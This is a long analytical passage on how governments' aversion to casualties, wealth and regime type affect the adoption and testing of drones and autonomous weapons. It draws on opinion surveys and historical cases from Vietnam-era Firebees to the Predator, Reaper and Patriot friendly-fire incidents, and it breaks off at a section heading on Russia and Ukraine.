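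Caverley's polls show how little some wars affect most people. In 2011, after a decade of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. In 1967, only 44% felt the Vietnam War had affected them personally, and more of those mentioned inflation than casualties. In 1957, when France was sending conscripts to Algeria, 51% of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9% called it the most important problem for themselves and their families.

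These polls show that voters felt sheltered, but not that they supported the wars for that reason. Still, if Caverley is right, voters should like autonomous weapons, which replace even more soldiers with equipment. They should also be happy to fund testing, since most of the money comes from the rich. They would be less willing to accept delay while their own soldiers are fighting. A government that listened to them would buy more test ranges and hire more testers, and would try not to make testing take longer.

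Moore's *Civilian Casualties, Democracy & Wealthy Countries* quotes the publisher's summary of Yagil Levy's book *Israel's Death Hierarchy*. According to the summary, Israel at first exposed soldiers from privileged classes to more risk than other soldiers and civilians. As the country became more sensitive to casualties, the state shifted risk from those soldiers to civilians and soldiers from poorer families. Later it used heavy firepower that put enemy civilians at the bottom of the hierarchy.

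Moore, a political scientist who had not yet read the book, generalised from the summary. Rich states have armies with few soldiers and expensive equipment, so they value each soldier highly. Elected leaders need votes from soldiers' families but not from foreigners. Moore concluded that rich democracies will choose weapons that spare their soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. Moore deduced this without data on weapons, but it agrees with the ranking that Sauer and Schörnig described and with what NATO did over Kosovo.

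The hierarchy matters for testing because it indicates which faults a government will look hardest for. A drone that occasionally attacks its own side's conscripts would cause an outcry if they came from influential families, but one that occasionally attacks a foreign bus might pass its trials with the fault uncorrected.

Wealth may also explain part of the apparent difference between regimes. *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke 2023) finds in three conflict datasets that battle deaths fall as countries grow richer, both for the rich countries and for their opponents. Gartzke argues that rich states seldom fight over land, because they can buy resources more cheaply than they can conquer them, and that wars over land kill the most soldiers. A poor autocracy may therefore lose more soldiers than a rich democracy because of what it is fighting for,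 so we can't tell from its death toll how much its people mind the losses.

### Autocracies that avoid losses

Beehner writes in *Russia is trying to limit its casualties in Syria* that Russia had more than 4,000 troops there and lost fewer than 50 in several years of fighting. People who call autocracies tolerant of losses usually have in mind a very different kind of case, such as Stalin's Soviet Union, which lost more than 8 million troops in the Second World War.

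That figure leaves out private military contractors. Russia gave much of the most dangerous fighting to mercenaries, and after reports that several hundred had died, the Kremlin scrambled to deny that the mercenaries existed. Beehner, who taught at West Point, thinks that the public minds less when hired fighters die and that a government can disown them more easily. Iran similarly used Afghan and Pakistani fighters and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The autocracies fighting in Syria also relied on sieges, artillery and crude bombing, which shifted the danger from their soldiers to civilians, much as Moore expects rich democracies to do.

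Beehner's explanation is that modern autocrats feel insecure at home. Only a third of Russians in one survey favoured military support for the Syrian government, so Vladimir Putin had good reason to keep Russian losses low. The argument is plausible, but Syria was a small war of choice, and the same government has accepted vastly greater losses in Ukraine since 2022. Americans, too, tolerated far more deaths in some wars than in others.

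Governments can also keep their regular soldiers out of danger by hiring mercenaries instead of buying drones, and a government that can hide mercenaries' deaths has less need for drones. Concern about casualties may therefore speed up autonomous weapons less in an autocracy than in a democracy, even if both governments are equally worried about their regular troops.

#### China's only children

The usual argument that China is sensitive to casualties starts from family size. Lacquement recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's argument that Americans no longer tolerate heavy losses because they have fewer children than earlier generations and are less willing to put them in danger. China limited most urban couples, and many rural ones, to one child from about 1980 to 2015. A Chinese soldier who dies may well be an only child, and the parents may have counted on that child for support in old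 age.

Russian and Ukrainian families are small, yet both countries have fought for years with heavy losses. This counts against Luttwak's argument that small families make a country less willing to accept casualties, as does the American survey on Congo, Iraq and Taiwan, in which the public accepted thousands of deaths in principle. If family size were decisive, Chinese leaders would have to fear casualties more than almost anyone. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, before most of its only children were born, so nobody can measure how Chinese support for a war changes as casualties rise, as Mueller did for the United States.

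China's response to a small clash hints at how its leaders expect the public to react to soldiers' deaths. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley, on their disputed border. Within about a day, India announced that 20 of its soldiers had died. China took eight months to announce four deaths, and a court then jailed a blogger who had questioned the number.

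#### Not minding and not being able to object

A government would have little reason to hide military deaths if its people were indifferent to them. Beijing's long silence and Moscow's denials about its mercenaries are therefore evidence that leaders expected people to mind, although they may also have wanted to keep information from an enemy. These governments' tolerance for losses depends on their control over information, so it may not last if the losses become too many to hide.

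Polls are a poor guide to discontent over casualties in autocracies, because people who cannot object safely may not answer honestly. Protests by soldiers' families, large payments to recruits and prosecutions for spreading casualty figures are better signs, since a government wouldn't spend money and effort containing discontent that did not exist. Autocrats may be punished less often than democratic leaders, but they may lose more when they are. Norpoth (2012) points out that people in fragile societies may turn against the whole political regime, whereas in a democracy they vote the leaders out.

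Democracies also keep some deaths from public view. In 1989 the Pentagon banned press coverage of coffins arriving at Dover Air Force Base, and it kept the ban for 20 years. Althaus and colleagues (2014) compared five American wars and found that the tendency to minimise their human costs had changed little over a century, despite large differences in censorship.

The distinction matters for weapons testing because a friendly-fire accident is easier to hide than a lost battle. If censors can suppress news of it, the minister who fielded the weapon too early escapes blame. But secrecy can also prevent other units, and the engineers who could repair the fault, from learning about it, so the regime may suffer repeated accidents.

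### Machines in place of soldiers

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke observe that the United States could lose its entire drone force without losing a pilot. They ran a series of survey experiments through the polling firm YouGov to test whether this makes Americans more willing to use force.

In one scenario, al Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and tried to bomb an airliner. Some respondents read that American paratroopers would attack the bases, and others read that drones would. Respondents preferred the drones, and Walsh and Schulzke attributed this to casualty aversion. However, they also told respondents who read about the drone strike that no American personnel would be at risk, so the comparison with paratroopers could not show whether people liked the drones for their safety or for some other reason, such as precision.

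In 2022, researchers presented a version of the scenario to 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, divided into three groups. One group read about paratroopers from their own country, a second about drones, and a third about drones with a reminder that none of their country's military personnel would be at risk. All rated the plan from 1 (definitely do not attack) to 7 (definitely attack).

Average support was 3.77 for the paratroopers, 4.00 for the drones and 4.06 for the drones with the reminder. The difference between paratroopers and drones was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from Poland. The reminder added almost no support, even though people who read it rated the death of their own soldiers as less likely (3.46 on a 7-point scale, against 3.99 for drones alone and 5.07 for paratroopers).

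The experiment shows that a government gains little by stressing the safety of its troops once people know that it is using drones. Europeans may still care about their soldiers. Most people know that a drone has no pilot aboard, so the reminder told them little new. The enemy was also a terrorist group that had attacked their own country, which may have made casualties seem worth it.

Civilian deaths moved opinion more. Two other groups read the reminder and then a statement either that drone strikes had often killed civilians or that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. To compare effects, the researchers divided each difference between groups by the spread of the answers. On this measure, support for drones with the reminder was 0.14 higher than support for paratroopers. The statement about civilian deaths reduced support by 0.27, almost twice as much, and the one about unconfirmed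 targets reduced it by 0.23. All these effects are small, but the respondents gave more weight to the weapon's mistakes than to the soldiers it spared. One would expect the opposite from a public that wanted machines in the field as fast as possible.

### How much error people accept from an autonomous weapon

All those drones had human pilots. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 American adults about a drone that picks its own targets. In their scenario, a UN force in Nigeria has found a suspected training camp of the insurgent group Boko Haram in a village. The commander can send a drone whose remote pilot chooses the target, or one whose program chooses it without further human input. Either drone keeps the UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

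Among respondents who were told nothing about the risk of mistakenly hitting civilians, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read risk figures that the researchers presented as data from previous operations. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when the two drones were equally likely to hit civilians, and rose by a further factor of ten when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit them. Starting from 7%, these ratios imply that about 13% chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 61% when it was slightly safer. Making it much safer added only about 5 more points, a difference that could be chance.

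People seem to assume that autonomous drones make more mistakes than piloted ones. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and the piloted one 37%. Even those who guessed that the risks were about equal tended to prefer the pilot, so fear of error doesn't fully explain the preference.

Accountability made little difference to support for autonomous drones in these surveys. Some respondents in the main experiment also read that officers in the chain of command would have to answer for unlawful civilian deaths. They were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were not noticeably more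 opposed to using one.

Rosendorf and colleagues studied dignity by asking 836 of the same people, a month after the main experiment, whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and what they thought of an automated method of execution. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link weakened when that drone was the safer one for civilians. In the other survey, 71% of the 1,037 respondents saw no difference in dignity between death by a piloted drone and death by an autonomous one, although 41% thought death by the autonomous drone was less ethical.

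This experiment is the most relevant to testing, because testers try to measure the risk of misidentification. It suggests that an army which could prove its autonomous drone slightly safer than a piloted one would win over most opponents. But respondents were simply told the error rates, whereas a real army has to run hundreds or thousands of trials to establish a low one. A government in a hurry might announce a low rate without running them. The experiment did not test whether people would believe a ministry's figure, or whether they would want to know how many trials it was based on.

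The scenario also put only civilians at risk. With no soldiers of their own to worry about, Americans cared a lot about foreign villagers, which fits the view that democracies show restraint once their own side is safe. The answers might have been different if the more accurate drone had required three more months of work while UN troops were dying.

In opinion polls, too, fear of malfunction is only one reason people give for opposing autonomous weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues cite Ipsos surveys in which about 61% of respondents across many countries opposed them. Of the opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction. Better testing directly addresses only the last concern. The moral objection looks less firm in the American experiment than in the Ipsos surveys, because a small improvement in accuracy moved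 about half the experiment's respondents.

### Lost drones and faulty drones

Officers also react less strongly to the loss of a machine than to the loss of a crew. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played American planners in a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia, and had 30 minutes to respond after Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an unmanned Predator, while the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people in it.

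None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, a fighter escort for the next drone or a flight path further from the border. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance that they were the three that lost crews is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Seven teams is a small sample, but Lin-Greenberg also reports that survey experiments with military officers supported the result.

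Governments have behaved in the same way. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard.

These cases support the prediction that nobody will march over lost machines, but they don't show how people react to a drone that fails by itself. The teams had an enemy to be angry with because the missile was Katunia's. If a drone attacks its own side, people will probably be angry with the manufacturer, the commander and the minister who approved it. Rosendorf and colleagues note that psychologists have found people forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's. A government might therefore lose more support if an autonomous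 weapon killed fifty of its soldiers by mistake than if the enemy killed fifty, although Mueller's formula treats the two cases alike.

Soldiers have a more direct stake than voters in which faults testers find. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who call in air strikes and found that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones, especially when friendly troops were close to the enemy and a mistake can kill the person who asked for the strike. The drones in the survey were remotely piloted, so troops distrusted them even though no machine was choosing targets. This supports Steckler's warning that troops will use a system only as widely as they trust it.

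Soldiers can also push for weapons to be fielded sooner. During Germany's long debate over whether to arm its drones, soldiers told politicians that with unarmed drones they could watch attacks on their camps but not defend their comrades. Many members of parliament accepted that argument.

### The demand for testing itself

These studies measured support for wars, for strikes and for one kind of drone over another. None measured how much testing people want, so any conclusion about testing drawn from them is an inference.

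Researchers could measure public demand for testing directly, without much difficulty, by describing the same drone to everybody and varying three facts: how many months the army tested it, how often it hit the wrong people, and how many soldiers died during the trials doing the job it was meant to take over. If respondents preferred longer trials even when the error rate stayed the same, that would show they value testing itself. If only the error rate changed their answers, a government could satisfy them by reporting a low one, at least until the first bad accident. Researchers could then describe such an accident and repeat the survey to find out whether people blame a minister more for a drone that had two weeks of trials than for one that had a year.

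## Who adopted unmanned weapons first, and how well tested they were

If governments buy unmanned weapons to protect their soldiers, the governments that fear casualties most should have bought them first. Researchers have checked this mainly by comparing democracies with other countries, assuming that democracies mind casualties more. They have recorded which countries own drones but have seldom studied how thoroughly anyone tested the drones before using them.

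### Which countries got drones

In 2011, the International Institute for Strategic Studies listed 34 countries as owners of medium or heavy drones. Sauer and Schörnig looked up each one in Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 (strongly autocratic) to 10 (strongly democratic). Twenty-four of the 34, or 71%, scored 6 or more, which the researchers counted as democratic. Somewhat more than half of all countries in the index reached that score at the time, so even a random set of 34 would have contained about 19 democracies. Nearly all the owners used their drones only for surveillance.

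In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset of drone proliferation and used it to study whether countries get drones because they want them or because they can. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most sophisticated ones.

Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than mixed regimes, which combine features of both. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that the two had different incentives, which fits Horowitz's later point about autocrats who distrust their own armed forces.

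A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), followed countries from 1994 to 2019 and found a different pattern. Until 2010, regime type had no significant effect on whether a country pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to do both. The researchers attribute the change to China, which began exporting armed drones and made them much easier for non-democracies to get. They also found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue armed drones, whatever the threats they faced.

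*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020, reprinted by Majalla) gives the underlying numbers. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

All three early owners were democracies, but this is weak evidence for the casualty argument. If about 55% of countries are democracies, three owners chosen at random will all be democracies about one time in six. The three were also rich, were fighting insurgents or terrorists, and either had advanced aircraft industries or could buy from an ally that did. Wealth, threat and supply can therefore explain who came first about as well as casualty aversion can, and supply explains who came next better than casualty aversion does.

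Sauer and Schörnig anticipated the objection about wealth. They argue that no country can afford everything, so money alone can't explain why a government chooses drones over something else. They cite the US Army's decision in 2004 to cancel the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, and turn to drones that were slow, easy to detect and technologically inferior. But the Army planned to spend much of the money it saved on buying and upgrading other crewed helicopters, which weakens the example.

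The growth of exports also weakens the link between a buyer's tolerance for losses and how well its weapons are tested, because a country that imports a finished drone gets whatever testing the manufacturer did. Jordan put its Chinese CH-4 drones up for sale in 2019 after only a few years of use. The same year, an American inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one fully usable CH-4 out of more than ten.

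### Replacing soldiers with machines

The statistics don't show why the early owners wanted drones. *Liberal Preferences as an Explanation for Technology Choices*, by Schörnig, explains this as a combination of "technology push" and "mission pull". Engineers made drones possible. Fear of falling behind rivals could explain why drones then spread around the world, but not why Western democracies promoted them from the start, before anyone else had them. Schörnig argues that these countries wanted to fight with few deaths among their own troops and fewer civilian deaths on the enemy side, and drones seemed to offer both.

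*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) treats an army as something like a factory that produces security from labour and capital. Armies have long replaced soldiers with tanks, artillery and aircraft, but combat requires so many judgements that somebody always had to be there to make them. Remote control lets that person work from far away. Armies should then replace soldiers with machines most where machines are cheap and people place a high value on soldiers' lives.

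A small calculation shows what this implies for reliability. Suppose a government can send either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and that it repeats any mission on which the drone fails. The drone is the better choice if

k / r < w + p × L

where k is the cost of sending the drone once, r the chance that it completes the mission, w the cost of sending the crewed aircraft, p the chance that its crew dies, and L what the government would pay to prevent those deaths. The lowest acceptable reliability is therefore k / (w + p × L).

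The more a government fears casualties, the less reliable a drone it will accept, but only if a failed drone hurts nobody and the mission can wait for another try. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 a mission and a crewed aircraft costs $40,000, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew. A government that would pay $10 million to save the crew counts the crewed mission as costing $50,000 in all, so it will use the drone only if the drone never fails. A government that would pay $60 million counts the crewed mission as costing $100,000, so it will accept a drone that fails half the time.

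The calculation also shows why the statistical studies have trouble separating wealth from casualty aversion. Drones cost a rich state less relative to its income, which lowers k, and the state may also value its soldiers' lives more highly, which raises L. Either change makes the state more likely to buy drones.

Sauer and Schörnig point out that machines also save on training, since they can go straight from the factory to the front, sometimes with the memory of a destroyed predecessor. That is true of each copy, but someone still has to test whether the design works. Testing does for a drone much of what training and exercises do for a soldier, and an army that skips it sends out the equivalent of an untrained recruit with every copy.

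Gartzke doubts that machines will make war bloodless. He argues that a state that sends robots instead of soldiers shows very little willingness to suffer for what it wants, so wars should become more frequent and less decisive. In his view, an enemy who can no longer find soldiers to kill will be more tempted to attack civilians, so a government that buys machines to avoid casualties may move some of the deaths to its own cities. His argument is theoretical, since no war has been fought without human combatants.

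### Unpopular presidents and worried officials

Looking at one country over time is a more direct way to study political pressure. In the conference paper *Fighting in the War Room*, Chávez and Gannon (2023) studied about 250 American military operations between 1989 and 2021. They ranked the means of force by the political risk of losing Americans, with ground troops the riskiest, followed by paramilitary forces, close air support, bombing, cruise missiles and drones. They asked whether presidents chose safer means when their disapproval rating had been higher the month before.

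Presidents chose less risky operations when disapproval was higher. This result was significant at the 5% level in all nine versions of the analysis, which combined three ways of scoring risk with three statistical models. All nine controlled for who was president, and some also compared operations within the same campaign. In the simplest version, a ten-point rise in disapproval lowers an operation's risk score by 0.3 standard deviations, which would reduce a 50% chance of exceeding a given level of risk to about 38%.

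Chávez and Gannon also found that the more casualties the United States had already suffered, the lower the technology it used, which is the opposite of what one would expect if deaths pushed presidents towards machines. They suggest that operations with many ground troops lose many troops, and that the military then sends replacements to carry on in the same way. That is plausible, but it means that their evidence links high-technology force to a president's unpopularity and not to casualties as such.

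They offer two other reasons why an unpopular president might prefer missiles and drones: civilians can control them more closely than a battalion in a city, and can more easily manage what the public hears about them. President Obama's decisions on Iraq fit all three reasons. As the 2012 election approached, the White House rejected one proposal after another for a force to stay behind, from at least 20,000 troops down to 10,000, while the CIA expanded its drone strikes elsewhere and Obama personally approved the names on its target list. (The dataset leaves out CIA strikes, so the study may understate how much presidents relied on drones.)

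A president choosing a weapon for next week's operation is limited to what the military already has. Cruise missiles count as high technology in this study, and the Navy had tested them for years. The results are therefore some evidence about the demand for weapons that keep Americans out of danger, but none about whether presidents would accept less testing to get them.

In his doctoral thesis, *Changing the Calculus of War*, Bennett (2024) asks the same question of other democracies. He excludes the United States because of its enormous military budget and its frequent interventions around the world, and compares Australia, Britain and Israel. He uses official documents and surveys to learn why political and military elites develop and use remote and autonomous weapons, and considers three motives: avoiding casualties, economic gain and strategic advantage.

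Bennett found that the evidence supported casualty aversion as the motive for adopting unmanned weapons in Britain and Israel, but that strategic advantage was the likelier motive in Australia. The reason for adoption therefore varies even among rich democracies with similar access to American technology. Officials also have good reason to tell a researcher that they want to save soldiers' lives, because that sounds better than wanting to help an arms manufacturer. Bennett compares only democracies, so his thesis can't show whether governments that tolerate losses adopt such weapons more slowly.

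The amount of testing has to be judged weapon by weapon. The best records are American, because the Pentagon's test office must report to Congress and publishes much of what it finds. No autocracy publishes anything similar. The cases below can therefore show how casualty-averse states behave, but not whether a state more tolerant of casualties would have tested the same weapon less.

### American drones over Vietnam

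The American military wanted to remove pilots from aircraft long before it could do so reliably. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) quotes the 1954 history of an Air Force drone unit, which described the pilot as the most costly part of the weapon and added that "aircraft are expendable; human life is not."

The Air Force came under pressure to move quickly after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane in 1960 and put its pilot, Gary Powers, on trial. It asked the Ryan company to turn its Firebee, a jet-powered target for gunnery practice, into a reconnaissance drone, which a small office bought outside the normal procurement process. The Firebee had already flown many times as a target, but the cameras, navigation and recovery system were new to this role. In August 1964, shortly after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the drones began flying over southern China, and soon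 over North Vietnam as well.

The drones came down by parachute, and early on they were often damaged when they landed or when the wind dragged them along the ground, so the Air Force began using helicopters to catch them in the air. By the end of the war it had flown about 3,400 drone missions and lost more than 550 drones, roughly one for every six flights. No air force could have kept flying crewed aircraft at that rate of loss. Lin-Greenberg notes that the US government usually refused to acknowledge drones that communist states shot down, even after those states had paraded the wreckage through their capitals.

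The Air Force used its Firebee drones to carry cameras rather than weapons. It launched a guided missile from one in a 1971 trial but never sent the armed version into combat, and by the end of the 1970s it had shut down its drone units. The Air Force was still concerned for its pilots, but once nobody was shooting at them, drones had to compete for funding with the crewed aircraft that pilots preferred.

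### Israeli drones after 1973

Israel lost about 100 aircraft in under three weeks in October 1973, many of them to Egyptian and Syrian missiles. The losses left its small air force short of aircraft and trained pilots, which mattered as much as the political problem they caused. Israeli companies then developed the Mastiff and the Scout, small propeller-driven drones that sent back live television pictures. In June 1982 Israel used drones to watch Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley and decoys to get the crews to switch on their radars. Its air force then destroyed most of the batteries in an afternoon.

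That attack came almost nine years after the losses, and Israeli crews had flown reconnaissance drones over Lebanon in the meantime. Israel has published little about its formal trials, so it is hard to say what testing it skipped. It seems to have tested the drones gradually in use rather than rushed them into service. If a surveillance drone fails, its crew loses the pictures, and engineers can fix the fault in the next one.

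The American purchase of an Israeli design went less smoothly. In December 1983 Syrian gunners shot down two US Navy jets over Lebanon, killing one airman and capturing another. Navy Secretary John Lehman quickly wanted drones that could spot targets for the fleet. Instead of developing its own, the Navy bought the Pioneer, derived from the Israeli drones, and had it aboard the battleship *Iowa* by the end of 1986. The Navy had little opportunity to try the drone at sea first. Radio interference from the ship's other equipment and the difficulty of flying into a recovery net caused a series of crashes. The Navy then spent about $50 million bringing its Pioneer systems up to a minimum standard, and in 1991 the drones directed battleship gunfire against Iraqi positions.

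The Pioneer is the clearest case of concern for airmen shortening testing. It also shows that a buyer can learn only so much from another user's experience, because the faults came mostly from using a drone designed for land on a ship full of transmitters.

#### A drone that attacks radars by itself

Israel's defeat by missile batteries in 1973 also helped create demand for a weapon that could attack them without a pilot. Israel Aircraft Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Harpy detects radar signals that match those in its memory and dives on the source. Nobody approves the individual target, so the Harpy is fully autonomous. Israel, a democracy, was therefore among the first countries to field an autonomous weapon.

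The United States was developing Tacit Rainbow, a missile similar to Israel's Harpy, but cancelled it in 1991 after rising costs and test failures. Both countries were casualty-averse democracies with the same reason to want such a weapon, but only Israel adopted one. Too little is public about the Harpy's trials to say whether Israel tested less or had a better design.

The Harpy is easier to test than a drone that must recognise a tank, because it homes in on radar signals, which can be compared with a list. But it can't detect whether a radar is next to a school, and it has no signal to follow if the radar's operators switch it off. The developers gave its successor, the Harop, less discretion by adding a camera and a human operator who can choose a target and call off the attack.

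### The Predator and the Reaper

The Predator, a remotely piloted drone, began as a Pentagon Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, a type of programme that gave troops a prototype before the military committed to full development. The demonstration ended in fiscal year 1996, according to the U.S. Air Force budget document *Endurance Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2002). By then the Predator had already flown over Bosnia, in 1995, about a year after its first flight. Commanders there wanted pictures without sending a pilot over air defences. The weather was a known problem, and the unit in Hungary stood down for the winter of 1997–98.

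*Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle 2011) traces the effort to arm the Predator drone from the spring of 1999 to the first weeks of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. During the Kosovo war, it had become clear that a Predator crew could watch a target leave while waiting for someone else to attack it. General John Jumper, who had commanded American air forces in Europe, pushed to put a missile on the drone, mainly to speed up attacks rather than to protect pilots. Engineers first fired a Hellfire from a Predator chained to the ground, because they were unsure whether the launch would damage the light airframe. They fired one in flight in February 2001, and the armed Predator was in combat eight months later.

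Meanwhile, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had tested the unarmed Predator and concluded in a 2001 report that it was "not operationally effective or suitable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* describes one difficulty. The drone could fly at 25,000 feet, above many anti-aircraft weapons, but its pictures from that height could be poor, so it sometimes had to descend to around 10,000 feet, where it was an easy target. The Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators by then, and an Air Force official said most went down over enemy territory.

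The Southeast Missourian's *Problems plague spy plane despite Afghan successes* reported that the drone also could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost. In six months, one in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed. Crews adapted by flying the drones only in perfect weather, according to AccessWDUN, an American news site. Thomas Christie, the director of the test office, wrote that the military had to correct the faults for the system to be effective.

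The Air Force's own testers considered the Predator troubled but still effective and suitable enough for use, according to Inside Defense, a trade publication. Both their assessment and the report covered a drone from before the Afghan war. The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about how well the drone needed to perform, a judgment that a willingness to lose machines can affect.

The government responded to the crashes by buying more Predators. President Bush's next budget asked for $158 million for 22 more and for upgrades to the existing ones. An official explained the reasoning at a Pentagon briefing in October 2001, according to a transcript kept by FAS, an association of American scientists. He called the drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing them, especially when the alternative was losing an aircrew.

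The Predator's failures rarely endangered Americans. The first American drone strike known to have killed American troops came in April 2011, almost ten years after the armed Predator entered combat. The people watching the video had mistaken the troops for insurgents. Foreign civilians were at greater risk. In February 2002 a CIA Predator killed three Afghan men who, according to local people, had been collecting scrap metal. Nobody has shown that better testing would have saved them, since people chose the target, but the episode did not slow the purchase of drones.

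#### The Reaper repeats the pattern

The Predator's larger successor, the Reaper, reached the war with even less operational testing. The Air Force sent it to the Middle East region before the planned operational test and without any dedicated operational testing, according to DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper Hunter Killer Armed Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*. The main evidence about its combat use came from a three-mission evaluation and from the developer's tests, which had limited realism. A law passed for 2007 required the test office to report to Congress on the early fielding, so legislators learned what testing the Air Force had left out.

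Here concern for soldiers was plainly a reason to field drones quickly. Roadside bombs were killing troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and drones could watch the roads. In April 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained publicly that the Air Force was too slow in getting surveillance aircraft to the troops.

The Reaper did fairly well when the full test came. In March 2009 DOT&E told Congress that it was suitable for operations and effective at attacking targets. The testers could not judge how well it found targets, because engineers had not finished integrating its radar. On the evidence available in 2009, waiting for the test would have denied troops a weapon that mostly worked, though the Air Force could not have known this when it sent the Reaper out.

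In *Perspectives on Acquisition, Test, and Early Fielding of UAV Systems*, Curt Cook, a Pentagon test official, took a less forgiving view of early fielding in general, arguing that most drone programmes had misused the demonstration process. Once the military sent a prototype to war, engineers had to maintain and repair it while developing the drone they had meant to build. Programme managers avoided tests of whole missions. Reliability, which Cook considered the most important quality in an unmanned aircraft, remained poor.

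Cook illustrated this with the chance of finishing a 24-hour mission without a failure. If failures occur at random, on average every m hours, that chance is e^(−24/m). A drone needs to average 108 hours between failures to have an 80% chance and 468 hours to have a 95% chance. One that averages 35 hours will fail on about half its missions. An unreliable drone may therefore save no soldiers when they need it, even if its crash kills no one. Cook preferred to spend money on making the fielded drones more reliable and to properly test those still in development.

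### The Patriot

Failures of the Patriot air-defence system can kill the troops it protects or the allied pilots flying nearby. It has done both.

During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army hurriedly adapted Patriot software to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and since a tenth has no exact binary form, the computer stored it with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After running continuously for 100 hours, it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the errors had added up to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Israelis had already warned the Army that accuracy declined during long runs, and engineers had written a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the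 day after the attack.

It is hard to say whether the Army moved too quickly or too slowly. A long trial would have exposed the clock error, but soldiers in range of Scuds could not wait for one. They needed a faster repair and a clear instruction to restart the computer more often.

The war increased the demand for missile defences, but rushing their development sometimes delayed them. THAAD, designed to intercept missiles at greater heights than Patriot, failed in the first six of its eight early attempts. According to DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), an urgent push to deploy a prototype had led to an overly optimistic schedule and inadequate ground testing, and the resulting failures, together with budget cuts, delayed the programme by several years. The test office credited much of the success of the new Patriot missile, the PAC-3, to extensive ground testing, although the comparison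 is imperfect because THAAD had the harder technical task.

In a trial with soldiers between March and June 2000, the PAC-3 version of the Patriot still misidentified objects, fired at debris and failed to engage some threatening missiles. The Army issued new software that September and ran further tests. By the end of 2001 the PAC-3 missile had hit nine of ten targets, but the test office noted that all the shots had been well within the missile's capabilities. All ten targets were also ones it was supposed to hit, so the shots gave no estimate of how often a battery would fire at a friendly aircraft.

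In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the returning jet as a radar-homing missile. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the jet's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked the communications to check with other units. The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. No one was hurt.

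Commanders then told crews to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April a battery's computer showed a false missile track, and the crew received an order to make the launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60,000 passes by friendly aircraft without a mistake to show that the rate was lower than that, and no range could stage so many. Testers could still have looked for the causes of the mistakes, and to some extent they had. A Pentagon science panel reported in 2005 that the Patriot had identified friendly aircraft poorly in many training exercises, and the panel could not understand why nobody had found the will to fix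 the problem. More tests would have helped little if the Army continued to ignore the results.

The panel also wanted crews to have more oversight of the system and better information about what was in the air around them. By slowing the system down to protect pilots, the Army would accept a somewhat greater risk to the soldiers the battery was guarding.

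## Russia and Ukraine: two armies with different tolerance for losses

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Russian and Ukrainian armies have used new automated weapons against each other along a single front. They fight in the same weather and terrain, jam each other's radios and copy each other's drones. No other case allows such a close comparison. The death tolls only partly support the common view that Russia tolerates losses and Ukraine fears them.

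### The dead on each side

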